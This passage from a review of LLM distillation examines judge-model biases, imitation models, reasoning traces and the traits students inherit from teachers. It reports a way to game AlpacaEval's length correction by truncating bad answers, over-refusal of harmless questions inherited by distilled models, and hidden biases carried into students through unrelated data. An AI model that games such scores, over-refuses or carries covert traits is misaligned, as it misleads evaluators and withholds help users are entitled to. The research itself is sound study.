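Zheng and colleagues also looked for biases. When they showed GPT-4 two similar answers in both orders, it chose the same answer both times in only 65% of cases, and otherwise it usually favoured whichever came first. This matters little for distilled models in particular, since AlpacaEval randomizes the order and MT-Bench grades answers one at a time. To test for a bias toward length, they padded 23 answers that contained a list with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 cases and GPT-4 in only 2, but the AlpacaEval experiments described below show that GPT-4 still favours longer answers.

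GPT-4 was worse at marking maths. On ten maths questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. It failed in only 3 cases when it first solved the problem itself and was then shown its solution as a reference. A judge like this can easily miss a loss like Zephyr's on GSM8K.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, deliberately damaged the answers of their best-scoring model, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, to test how different flaws affect a judge's scores. They used Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests on which a judge compares each answer with one from an early GPT-4. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.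 The comparison is a little unfair to the judge, because one altered fact in a long answer is easy to overlook and most users would also dislike a sarcastic assistant. Still, a student that has picked up its teacher's tone but gets facts wrong would lose little of its score.

Feuer and colleagues also had four judges grade style, correctness and three other qualities separately. Across models, the style grade correlated almost perfectly with the overall grade (0.999, against 0.88 for correctness). This doesn't prove that style determines the overall grade, because a judge may give higher style grades to answers it already rates highly overall.

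The training comparison is more informative about Zephyr. It compares Llama 3 8B models after SFT on three datasets with versions that also went through DPO on UltraFeedback. The knowledge score is an average of several tests with answer keys and has a margin of error of about 0.5.

| SFT data | Knowledge, before and after DPO | Arena-Hard, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
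| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The judge's score rose and knowledge fell every time. The last row uses nearly the same recipe as Zephyr on a different base model, with 200,000 UltraChat dialogues followed by about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Tunstall and colleagues tested their intermediate models only on the two chat benchmarks, so we can't tell from their figures at which stage Zephyr lost knowledge. Feuer and colleagues' result suggests that the preference stage caused part of the loss.

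### Judges that share a family with the model

A judge may also give higher scores to text like its own. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favor its own answers. They thought they had too little data to determine whether judges have this bias.

In a larger test, reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B Chat summarize 2,000 news articles. Each model then judged its own summaries against those of the other two and of people. For each pair of models, they added up the average preference each model had for its own summaries over the other's. Two judges with the same standards would total 1, because if one gives its own summaries 0.6, the other should give its own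 0.4. The totals were above 1, which points to self-preference without anyone having to decide which summaries were better.

GPT-4 also identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. When Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own text, self-preference increased as recognition improved. They treat this as evidence that recognition causes the preference, though they say the correlation alone can't prove it.

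A distilled model and its judge are different models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this situation, because its judges never graded their own answers but did grade those of other models from the same developer's family. Judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families compared answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. Awuni and colleagues measured bias by checking whether a family's answers got more support from that family's judge than from the other three. Simply checking whether the Qwen judge preferred Qwen answers made it look very biased, mainly because those answers were good and every judge liked them. All four families' judges favored their own family, by between 3.4 percentage points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. Adding blind human ratings of the same answers to the analysis did not shrink the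 effect.

Judges assigned same-family text about twice the probability per token that they assigned other text, and adjusting for this reduced their extra support for same-family text by 61%. SFT on a teacher's text trains a student to write text to which the teacher assigns high probability, so a teacher would probably favour its students for the same reason.

A student model could also score higher if it shares mistakes with its judge. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that GPT models served as judges in 36 of 49 studies and as the only judges in 27. It argues that a GPT judge will pass clinical errors that GPT models systematically miss. A student that learned those errors from a GPT teacher would lose no points for them.

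### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested the teacher–student case directly. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the base models Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each teacher's answers. They then compared the students in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, with each pair's two teachers as judges.

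The preference leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as judge. If $W_{\text{own}}$ is a student's win rate under its own teacher and $W_{\text{other}}$ its win rate under the other one, its leakage is

$$\frac{W_{\text{own}}-\bar W}{\bar W},\qquad \bar W=\frac{W_{\text{own}}+W_{\text{other}}}{2}$$

and the pair's score is the average over the two students. For evenly matched students, a score of 23.6% means that each wins 61.8% of comparisons under its own teacher and 38.2% under the other.

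That was the score for Mistral 7B with GPT-4o and Gemini. Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the training data for this pair.

| Link between judge and training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the responses | 23.6% |
| A model fine-tuned on the judge's text wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's own series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from another series by the same developer wrote them | 2.8% |
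| The judge only ranked responses, and the student ran DPO | 5.2% |

Zephyr's case resembles the last two rows. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from an earlier series than GPT-4, wrote Zephyr's training dialogues, and GPT-4 ranked its preference pairs. Even added together, 2.8% and 5.2% are about a third of the figure for a student trained on its judge's own text. The match is loose because Li and colleagues tested the cross-series case in reverse, with GPT-3.5 Turbo judging students of GPT-4o, and their scores don't convert into MT-Bench points. Still, their results suggest that Tunstall and colleagues' caveat applies more strongly to many other distilled models than to Zephyr.

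A weakness of the leakage score is that it can be high even if one of the two judges is impartial. In a contest between two students, one's gain is the other's loss, so the score measures only the judges' disagreement in the expected direction. All of the large scores involve Gemini, while GPT-4o paired with Llama 3.3 gave −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students. Gemini may have been the biased judge, or GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences.

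Separate evidence on GPT-4 comes from Li and colleagues, who compared its verdicts with existing human judgments of paired answers. In each pair, one answer came from Vicuna, Alpaca or another model they class as a student of GPT-4. GPT-4 wrongly sided with the student more often than with the opponent, by 17.8 points. A correction based on a separate set of examples cut the difference to 7.3 points, but telling the judge to be fair did not help.

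The bias doesn't seem to come from recognition, as it might in self-preference. The judges did no better than guessing when asked to identify their students' answers. The answers do differ in detectable ways, since a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting had almost the same effect. Rewriting also makes all the answers sound a bit like the rewriter, which may account for some of the drop. Leakage was lowest on maths questions and higher on writing and programming.

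In each model family that Li and colleagues tested, the smallest student, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, had the highest leakage. They suspect that small models mostly learn the features that recur in every response, such as format. If so, model judges overrate distilled models most at the sizes where people most want to know whether distillation works.

### Taking length out of AlpacaEval

Length is the easiest of these biases to correct. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) first showed how much length affects win rates. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers is 50% by definition. Prompting the model to be concise lowered this to 22.9%, and prompting it to give as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

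Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It begins with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice:

$$P(\text{model wins})=\sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $m$ is the model under test, $b$ is the baseline and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The difference $\theta_m-\theta_b$ is the model's general advantage. In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is how strongly length influences the judge for this pair. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The parameter $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$ for the baseline, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ lets the model's advantage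 vary with that difficulty.

The fitting takes two stages. Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties $\gamma_x$ once, from all the models on the leaderboard together. They hold these fixed and fit the remaining coefficients for each model separately, so that adding a new model doesn't change anyone else's score. Then they set the length term to zero, compute the predicted probability of winning for each of the 805 instructions, and average:

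$$\text{win rate}_{\text{LC}}=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x)\big]$$

With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores ranged only from 41.9% (concise) to 51.6% (detailed). But a developer could exploit the correction by cutting a model's bad answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributes their losses to length. In a test, this raised a score from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$ reduced the inflated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the original.

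The models that fell furthest in the ranking after the correction for length were open models trained with RLHF or similar methods. One of them, a Mistral model trained with DPO, had given answers 28% longer than GPT-4 Turbo's, and its score fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Length bias therefore inflates the scores of directly trained models too, and correcting for it doesn't necessarily make distilled models look worse by comparison.

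Any other feature that raises a model's scores from the judge stays in $\theta_m$. If GPT-4 favours a student's familiar phrasing or bulleted lists, the regression counts that as quality. Dubois and colleagues note that terms for such features could be added, but phrasing is much harder to measure than length. They also compared corrected scores from three judges. Mistral Large gave itself 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus 28.2%. Some of that gap is general leniency, since Mistral Large also scored the three other models 4 to 10 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did. All three judges ranked the models in the same order.

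### Zephyr and Llama-2-Chat in human votes

Chatbot Arena, a website run by the research group LMSYS, provides a check on model judges' scores by collecting votes from visitors. Each visitor enters a prompt, votes for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and then learns the models' names. The votes determine each model's rating. A model rated $\Delta$ points above another should win a share of $1/(1+10^{-\Delta/400})$ of the votes between them, counting a tie as half a win (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026).

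Human voters rated Llama-2-Chat 70B above Zephyr, the reverse of their MT-Bench order. In a December 2023 update to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), Llama-2-Chat 70B scored 1069 and Zephyr 1045, each with more than 8,000 votes. *Polyrating* (2024), which proposes a different way of computing such ratings, reports a wider gap, well outside the margins of error. The AlpacaEval 2.0 scores in *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary* (2023) also put Llama-2-Chat ahead.

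| Measure | Who judges | Zephyr 7B | Llama-2-Chat 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | GPT-4 | 7.34 | 6.86 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | GPT-4 Turbo | 11.0% | 13.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, December 2023 | Visitors | 1045 | 1069 |
| Polyrating | Visitors | 1057 | 1097 |

MT-Bench ranks the two models differently from both versions of AlpacaEval, where Llama-2-Chat came first, though its lead in the original version is within the noise. GPT-4's bias toward models distilled from it can't be the whole reason, because GPT-4 models judged all three tests. With only 80 questions, MT-Bench may be too small to rank two models this close together.

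The reversal is also mild. Llama-2-Chat would win about 53% of votes against Zephyr according to the LMSYS ratings and 56% according to Polyrating's. Winning 44% to 47% of the time is still impressive for Zephyr, which has a tenth of the parameters, even if some of the credit belongs to its base model, Mistral 7B, which is much newer than Llama 2 and stronger for its size.

Other distilled models did better. In the December ratings, three 7B models built on Mistral 7B rated slightly higher than Llama-2-Chat 70B: Starling (1083), OpenChat 3.5 (1077) and OpenHermes 2.5 (1075). All three learned from the text or rankings of OpenAI's models. Their leads amount to only a percentage point or two of the vote, and OpenHermes had just 1,180 votes, but the votes came from people judging blind, without GPT-4. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives Google's distilled 27B model a rating of 1338, ahead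 of the far larger DeepSeek-V3 at 1318.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists Arena ratings, which come from human votes, adjusted for style. Starling (1083) stays ahead of Mistral-Instruct v0.2 (1067), so layout and length alone don't explain its success. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, which uses a GPT-4 judge, reverses the order, with Starling at 14.7% and Mistral-Instruct at 17.1%. In this case, Starling did worse against Mistral-Instruct with the GPT-4 judge than with human voters, even though it was trained on GPT-4's rankings.

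Across many models, judge scores follow human votes closely. Dubois and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between the rankings of 38 models on AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, which rose to 0.98 with length control. Li and colleagues found that three Vicuna models ranked only 1.33 places higher on average in AlpacaEval 2.0 than in the Arena. A model judge is therefore a decent guide to which of two models people will prefer, at least when the models aren't close in quality.

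People's preferences between answers don't directly measure how much capability a model has lost. Feuer and colleagues compared rankings of eight leading models. The rankings from LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests with answer keys, agreed closely with each other (a correlation of 0.94). They agreed less well with the human-voted Chatbot Arena (0.65 and 0.68) and least with the model-judged Arena-Hard (0.51 and 0.40). Voters rarely check every fact in an answer, and models that imitate ChatGPT's style have fooled crowdworkers.

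Chat ratings are particularly unsuited to measuring capability cost, because a base model barely works as a chatbot. In the November 2023 Arena ratings in *leaderboard table 20231116* (2023), the base model LLaMA-13B has a rating of 789, and Alpaca-13B, which is LLaMA-13B fine-tuned on text by an OpenAI model, has 893. The 104-point gap means that Alpaca would win about 65% of votes against LLaMA, but their scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, were almost the same, at 48.1 for Alpaca and 47.0 for LLaMA.

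## Tests of whether imitation transfers ability or only style

Alpaca's chat rating rose substantially while its MMLU score barely changed, as we would expect if a student model mainly learns its teacher's style. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley tested this explanation by training their own imitators of ChatGPT, and concluded that imitation transfers little else. Microsoft's Orca researchers then argued that small models can learn to reason from a teacher if its answers include enough explanation. Later experiments with long reasoning traces support parts of both positions.

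### The ChatGPT imitators of 2023

In 2023, several open models seemed to have nearly caught up with ChatGPT, and Vicuna's developers claimed their model had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They used plain SFT to train the base models GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and Meta's LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on ChatGPT's answers, and varied the amount of text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

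Their main dataset, a broad one, combined about 50,000 conversations from the ShareGPT website, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. They also built a narrow dataset of 6,000 examples by having ChatGPT write questions and answers like those in Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia.

About 70 crowdworkers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated roughly 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, and GPT-4 as judge showed the same trends. Tests with answer keys gave a very different result. On MMLU, Natural Questions and HumanEval (a programming test), the models trained on the broad dataset did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse. These are the Natural Questions scores, on which ChatGPT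 itself got 31:

| Model | Base | After broad imitation | After narrow imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Narrow imitation closed about a third of the 7B model's gap to ChatGPT and almost two thirds of the 13B model's. Gudibande and colleagues take this as evidence that imitating one specific behavior is feasible but imitating everything is not. But some of both changes may come from the form of the answers. Natural Questions accepts only an exact match, so ChatGPT-style paragraphs can lose points, as InstructGPT's full sentences probably did on SQuADv2. And 6,000 examples are unlikely to contain most of the facts in the test, so the narrow dataset probably taught the models to give short answers from what they already knew. Gudibande and colleagues similarly think that fine-tuning in general trains a model to extract its own knowledge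 and adds little to it.

Adding more imitation data barely changed the crowdworkers' ratings, and some test scores fell further below the base model's. Using a larger base model raised both the ratings and the test scores. Resemblance to ChatGPT, however, kept increasing with the data. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, base LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, and the model trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT itself contained a list in 83% of cases. In one example, the imitation model explained the difference between two reinforcement learning algorithms in the same format as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a closing summary, but everything in its answer was wrong, while nearly everything in ChatGPT's was right.

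The finding that broad imitation adds no ability did not hold in every experiment, even with the same base model and similar data. Zheng and colleagues' LLaMA-7B gained almost 12 points on MMLU after training on the full ShareGPT collection. The Berkeley team may have seen no such gain because it made only one pass over its data, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

### Orca and the case for explanations

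A month later, Microsoft presented Orca, a 13B model it had built on LLaMA, and explained the same failure differently. *A Survey on Symbolic Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024) summarizes Microsoft's view that earlier imitators had learned from too few examples, which were too similar to one another and had too little information in each answer. When the answer to a hard question is terse, the student model can learn only from the conclusion.

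Orca's developers therefore collected explanation traces, answers that include the teacher's reasoning. They added instructions such as "think step-by-step" to ordinary tasks and trained the student on the teacher's responses. *Orca 2* (Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues, 2023) puts the data at 5 million answers from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4, compared with fewer than 100,000 conversations and answers in the Berkeley experiment. According to the survey, Orca more than doubled Vicuna-13B's score on Big-Bench Hard, which contains difficult reasoning tasks, and scored 42% higher than Vicuna-13B on AGIEval, which contains admission and professional exams. Both figures are relative gains, so the differences in points are much smaller.

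For Orca 2, Mitra and colleagues added 817,000 examples and changed how they used the teacher's instructions. They had noticed that GPT-4's success on a task depends on the method it is told to follow. By default, GPT-4 failed to put five shuffled sentences of a story in order, but it succeeded when told to find the theme, look for causes and effects, pick the first sentence and then arrange the rest. They used such task-specific instructions to generate the teacher's answers, but in the training data they replaced the instructions with a general one to be careful and helpful, a technique they call prompt erasure. The student sees a good solution without the instructions behind it, so it has to learn which method suits which task. They didn't compare Orca 2 with a model trained with the instructions left in, so it's unclear how much erasing them helped.

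Orca 2 13B, WizardLM and Llama-2-Chat are all built on Llama 2 13B. WizardLM is an imitation model like Vicuna, while Llama-2-Chat was trained with RLHF. All three answered without worked examples.

| Test | Orca 2 | WizardLM | Llama-2-Chat | Did Orca 2 train on the test's training portion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 59.1 | 48.6 | 25.1 | Yes |
| DROP | 58.0 | 46.0 | 40.7 | Yes |
| ARC, harder questions | 83.4 | 50.4 | 61.2 | Yes |
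| CRASS (reasoning about what would have happened otherwise) | 86.9 | 67.9 | 61.3 | No |
| MMLU | 57.7 | 42.8 | 49.1 | No |
| MT-Bench | 6.15 | 6.36 | 6.64 | No |

Orca 2 scored highest on the tests with answer keys and lowest on MT-Bench, where GPT-4, one of its teachers, was the judge. This reverses the Berkeley team's finding and is hard to explain if Orca 2 learned only style. Its lead on CRASS is the best evidence of transferred reasoning, because it was not trained on that dataset. Its GSM8K result is weaker evidence. The first Orca scored only 26.5 on GSM8K despite training on 6 million explained answers, and the big improvement came with a newer base model and 160,000 maths problems, some from GSM8K's training set.

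Orca 2's lead on MMLU shrinks to 3 points when Llama 2 13B is given worked examples, a setup for which Mitra and colleagues mention a published score of 54.8. They also agree with the Berkeley team that imitation training doesn't necessarily teach new knowledge, and they recommend Orca 2 for reasoning over text that the user supplies. The two teams therefore disagree about reasoning, where Orca was trained on richer answers and vastly more of them. The Berkeley team had said that broad imitation might work with an enormous and more varied dataset.

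Neither project trained a directly aligned model for comparison. Gudibande and colleagues tried only SFT and say that using the teacher for RLHF might have worked better. Llama-2-Chat is the closest to a control for Orca 2 because they share a base model. But as far as we know, Llama-2-Chat had no comparable training on GSM8K or DROP, and it had extensive safety training. Mitra and colleagues found that Llama-2-Chat sometimes refused harmless completion questions on safety grounds. In an automated safety test, 13.5% of Orca 2's conversations about violence produced harmful content, compared with 0.2% for Llama-2-Chat, so the two models were far from equally aligned.

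A proper control would give Llama 2 the same questions, let it write its own solutions and reward the ones that match the answer key. Without that control, we can't tell whether Orca 2 improved because GPT-4's explanations were good or because it trained on more than 1,400 kinds of task. We also can't tell how much capability Llama 2 would have lost if it had been trained directly without Meta's heavy safety work.

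### Small students and long reasoning traces

Since 2025, much imitation has used reasoning traces, in which a large model works through a problem at length, tries different approaches and checks its work. These are a much more extensive form of explanation trace, and the smallest student models do not always benefit from training on them.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten already aligned models on solutions to the same 7,500 maths problems. In one comparison the solutions were either short or long. In the other they came from a small or a large teacher of the Qwen2.5 family. The scores are averages over five maths tests:

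| Student | Short traces | Long traces | Small teacher | Large teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.5 | 15.8 | 18.5 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.1 | 32.5 | 31.2 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 35.2 | 25.1 | 25.6 |

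Li and colleagues conclude that models of up to 3 billion parameters don't reliably benefit from long traces or large teachers. Their evidence about long traces is stronger than their evidence about large teachers. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises the five-test average by 0.7 points. Several differences between teachers are no larger than that, and only the two smallest students did clearly worse with the large teacher.

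Training on long traces mostly changed how likely the students were to use words such as "wait" and "but". The 3B Qwen model sometimes repeated itself without stopping. It did best on a mixture of one long trace for every four short ones, averaging 45.9, perhaps because the mixture kept some of the habit of considering alternatives without the repetition.

More data seems to remove much of the difficulty small students have in learning from long reasoning traces. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one teacher answer each prompt twice, with its reasoning mode on and off, and trained Qwen2.5 base models on one set of answers or the other. With 1.3 million general examples, a 1.5B student scored 43.7 on open-ended maths when trained on reasoning traces and 24.1 when trained on plain answers. For a 0.5B student, reasoning traces raised the maths score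 by 4.7 points but lowered the score on general multiple-choice questions by 6.1. Li and colleagues used less than a hundredth as many problems, which may be why their 1.5B student did so much worse with long traces.

Training on maths traces instead of plain maths answers lowered students' scores on general open-ended questions, and the smallest student lost the most. The score fell from 31.8 to 8.2 for the 0.5B student, from 59.8 to 48.6 for the 3B student, and from 70.8 to 69.2 for the 14B student. Since the prompts and teacher were identical, the loss must come from the long format in combination with the narrow subject. Some of it may be recoverable, because a small model that keeps writing until it reaches the length limit gets no credit even if it could have answered correctly. Boizard and colleagues found that traces for wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as those for correct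 ones.

Traces also take more compute to produce and to learn from. For the same training compute, a larger student trained on plain answers did at least as well as a smaller one trained on traces. Every student in both experiments learned from a teacher, so the results help a developer choose what to distill but don't show whether direct training would have preserved more capability.

What a student learns from traces can be both useful and superficial. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 with instruction-tuned models of the same size and family. The distilled models were more accurate across six reasoning tasks, averaging 90.0% against 85.7%. They also wrote far more, but didn't match R1 in how they varied length between problems. The length of R1's traces had a correlation of 0.64 with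 the time people took to solve the same problems. The correlation was only 0.34 for the distilled models, lower than the 0.53 for the instruction-tuned models. Some of the instruction-tuned models were not the students' starting points, so the difference is not a clean before-and-after change. It is a loss of efficiency rather than accuracy, since the students solved more problems.

### Better answers with less reliable facts

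Factual recall often gets worse even when reasoning improves. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared reasoning models with the models they were trained from on two tests of short factual answers, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which made large maths gains in Harmon and colleagues' comparison, scored 47.2% on TriviaQA, compared with 63.2% for its base model, and 3.9% on SimpleQA, compared with 7.2%. The other four distilled models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, each lost between 0.4 and 2.8 points, averaged over the two tests.

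Direct training did not by itself prevent losses on TriviaQA. Two 7B models trained only by reinforcement learning on checkable problems lost 20 and 30 points, although their base models differed from those of the distilled models. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that R1-distilled models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters made more false statements than their instruction-tuned counterparts on three further benchmarks.

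Yao and colleagues argue that forgetting alone can't explain the losses. They found that distilled models kept rewording one mistaken line of thought until they gave the wrong answer. Still, a 16-point drop on TriviaQA is a loss of capability for anyone who uses the model as trained, whether the model has lost the facts or its new habit of reasoning interferes with recalling them.

A rising score can hide this kind of damage, as one study of medical questions found. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B on a much larger DeepSeek model's worked answers to medical exam questions. When they took the most common of 64 sampled answers to each test question, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.4%. But the share of written steps that a model judged to contain factual errors also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%, compared with 17.3% for the teacher.

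The exact percentages depend on the judge, but other judges also found more erroneous steps after distillation. A clinical expert who reviewed 150 steps without knowing their source flagged 27.4% of the original model's steps and 40.7% of the distilled model's. Even on questions that both models answered correctly, erroneous steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

Jiang and colleagues traced the better answers mostly to a modest improvement in how the student chose between answers the original model could already give. Distillation changed the most common answer from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. In 123 of the 159, the right option had been the original model's second most frequent choice. The student also learned to write like a medical expert without the knowledge to get each claim right, which is close to what the Berkeley team saw in 2023.

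This did not happen to every student. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 48.6% to 67.6% after the same kind of training, and its erroneous steps fell from 56.5% to 49.1%. The teacher's text gave this weak student real competence. The stronger Llama 3.1 8B followed Qwen's pattern, while Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed smaller increases in errors. On ARC, where a short explanation is closely tied to the answer, errors didn't increase. Jiang and colleagues think the danger is greatest when the answer is one letter and a long explanation goes mostly unchecked.

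Choosing a teacher for a student is still largely trial and error. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes testing each trace first by showing the student part of a correct solution and measuring how often it finishes the rest.

### Habits and preferences that come from the teacher

Alignment training gives a teacher model habits that distillation can pass to a student, even if the student's developers didn't intend it. A habit counts as a loss of capability only if it stops the student from doing something it could do before.

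Stock disclaimers, like those the first version of Zephyr picked up from GPT-3.5, usually affect a model's style rather than its capability. A disclaimer before a good answer does no harm, but one that replaces the answer reduces capability. Vocabulary is also part of style. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), the distilled model uses connecting words about as often as its teacher, R1.

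A change in how a student reasons is harder to classify as ability or style. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-8B backtracked 11.9 times per thousand tokens before training and 0.27 times after SFT on chemistry solutions by the large model Kimi K3, almost exactly the rate in the teacher's text. The teacher had been shown the correct result in advance, so it had little need to backtrack. A student that doesn't know the result might suffer from losing the habit, but the counts alone establish only a change in style.

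False self-identification, as when another company's model introduces itself as ChatGPT, doesn't prove that a model learned from the named developer's models, though it looks like the clearest trace of a teacher. *STEMMA* (2026) used adversarial prompts to make models misstate their origin, and most of those that named another developer named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) points out that ordinary training data is full of references to OpenAI, from which a model can pick up the association. Whatever its source, the mistake concerns one fact and doesn't affect the model's other abilities.

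A model can also inherit its teacher's refusals, which affect users more than its style does. The models that Gudibande and colleagues trained to imitate ChatGPT became less toxic because they learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT did, so their developers didn't have to collect safety data. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes a more specific inherited behavior in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. On some prompts, the first sentence of the model's reasoning largely determined whether it would refuse. The same patterns appeared in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has a different base model but the same teacher.

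Students can also become too cautious. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled reasoning models refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5% for instruction-tuned models, though this doesn't show that their teachers refused as often. Excessive refusal does not always transfer. *SafeSteer* (2026) used on-policy distillation from a teacher that refused nearly all of AlpacaEval's harmless requests, and the students did not become excessively cautious. When a student does inherit excessive refusal, users lose answers that the student may still know.

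### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Some traits can pass from a teacher model to a student through text unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) describes the best-known example, in which a teacher that prefers a certain animal writes sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on those numbers comes to prefer the same animal.

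The original explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same parameters. Suppose training gave the teacher the preference by moving its parameters in some direction. A student that starts from the same parameters and learns to reproduce any of the teacher's outputs will tend to move in a similar direction, and so acquire some of the preference. If the student starts from different parameters, the same change may not produce the same preference. Zephyr and Orca 2 did not start from the same parameters as OpenAI's models, so they are unlikely to have acquired traits from those models in this way.

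Related effects do cross between model families, however. Jürß and Liò cite work in which teachers with a hidden bias wrote concise answers to ordinary requests. Models from other families trained on these answers picked up the bias, even after filters had removed every explicit mention of it. The mechanism is unsettled. Other studies they cite trace the signal to a small number of tokens, or find that the original effect appears only with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added parameters.

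In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested a case closer to everyday distillation. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing and one less willing to accept harm to people in order to reach a goal. Both versions then answered the same science and maths questions, and the students trained only on the correct answers. In a separate test that forced a choice between a business goal and people's safety, a Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-avoiding teacher chose safety 58.7% of the time, compared with 31.0% for a student of the harm-accepting teacher. For Granite-4.1-8B, which is from a different model family than the teachers, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%.

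This difference did not show up in the students' academic scores. The two Qwen students got 56.0% and 57.9% on unseen science and maths questions, too close to tell apart, and the two Granite students were within 0.1 points of each other. Ordinary safety tests, which count how often a model complies with harmful requests, showed no consistent difference either. A changed preference is not a loss of capability, but it could matter a great deal to someone who deploys the model.

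About 2% of the tokens accounted for much of the gap between the students. At these tokens, the two teachers would have chosen different next words, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "rather". Leaving them out of training cut the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. On-policy distillation, which uses no teacher-written text, still produced gaps of 7 and 9 points. The gap was smaller with teachers built on a Mistral model, and Granite students of those teachers hardly differed.

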